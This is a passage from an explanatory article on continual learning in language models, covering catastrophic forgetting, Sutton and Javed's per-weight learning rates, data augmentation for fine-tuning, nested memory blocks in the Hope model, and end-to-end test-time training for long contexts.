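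Sutton wants more than this. When asked about in-context learning and saved memories in the Sequoia Capital interview, he replied that the models' "weights never change". Creating a language model required forming many new concepts, all by changing weights, and he wants that process to continue. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but thinks a system must also be able to revise what it has relied on for years. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

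### From the context into the weights

Javed explains that fine-tuning a model on everything it reads works badly when the data comes from one person, because updating a whole network on a single new example damages what it already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The coding tool Cursor avoids it by pooling data from many users before each update of its autocomplete model, but this means that users cannot train their own versions.

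Sutton thinks that better algorithms can prevent catastrophic forgetting. He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change with each new example, and keep adding units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. He and Javed expect to train new models from scratch this way, because the learning rates have to be learned too. Their company depends on this idea, and the interview includes no results for a language model.

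Another approach uses in-context learning to prepare the data for fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training facts and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning data. On the fictional celebrities, this raised the fine-tuned model's score from almost zero to about the level of in-context learning. On the hierarchy of categories, it often did even better than in-context learning. The added sentences contained no new facts, but they stated conclusions that the model had not learned from fine-tuning on the original text.

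This is close to what Karpathy imagines as a substitute for sleep. He thinks people build up a context during the day and distil part of it into their brains at night. A language model could similarly go over what happened, generate training data from it and update a small set of weights for each user. The experiment shows that part of this works for a fixed set of facts, though it takes more computation. It doesn't show that a model could repeat the process every night without forgetting.

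Behrouz and colleagues want to change the network itself. In a transformer, the information that attention uses changes with every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. They describe these as two extremes and propose adding a series of memory blocks between them that update at different rates. A fast block adapts at once but soon forgets, while a slow one keeps knowledge longer and can help restore what the fast one loses. Their model, Hope, combines these blocks with a component that learns how to update itself. They tested it on learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, among other tasks. They call the results promising but present the model as a proof of concept.

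Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a fairly standard transformer that attends only to recent tokens. The model continues to train on next-token prediction as it reads, which compresses the earlier text into its weights. During the original training, they optimised the starting weights so that these later updates would work well. The predictions of a 3-billion-parameter model improved with longer contexts in the same way as those of a transformer with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, the model was 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention transformer, because its time per token did not grow with the length of the context.

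Because the method compresses the text, it was much worse than full attention at finding one exact detail in a long text. It also treats each text separately, so it helps a model read one long context but not remember it afterwards. The training for individual ARC puzzles had the same limit. Changing weights at test time therefore does not by itself give a model the lasting learning that Sutton and Karpathy want. For that, developers would have to keep the updates, and the model would have to remain good at everything else after thousands of them.
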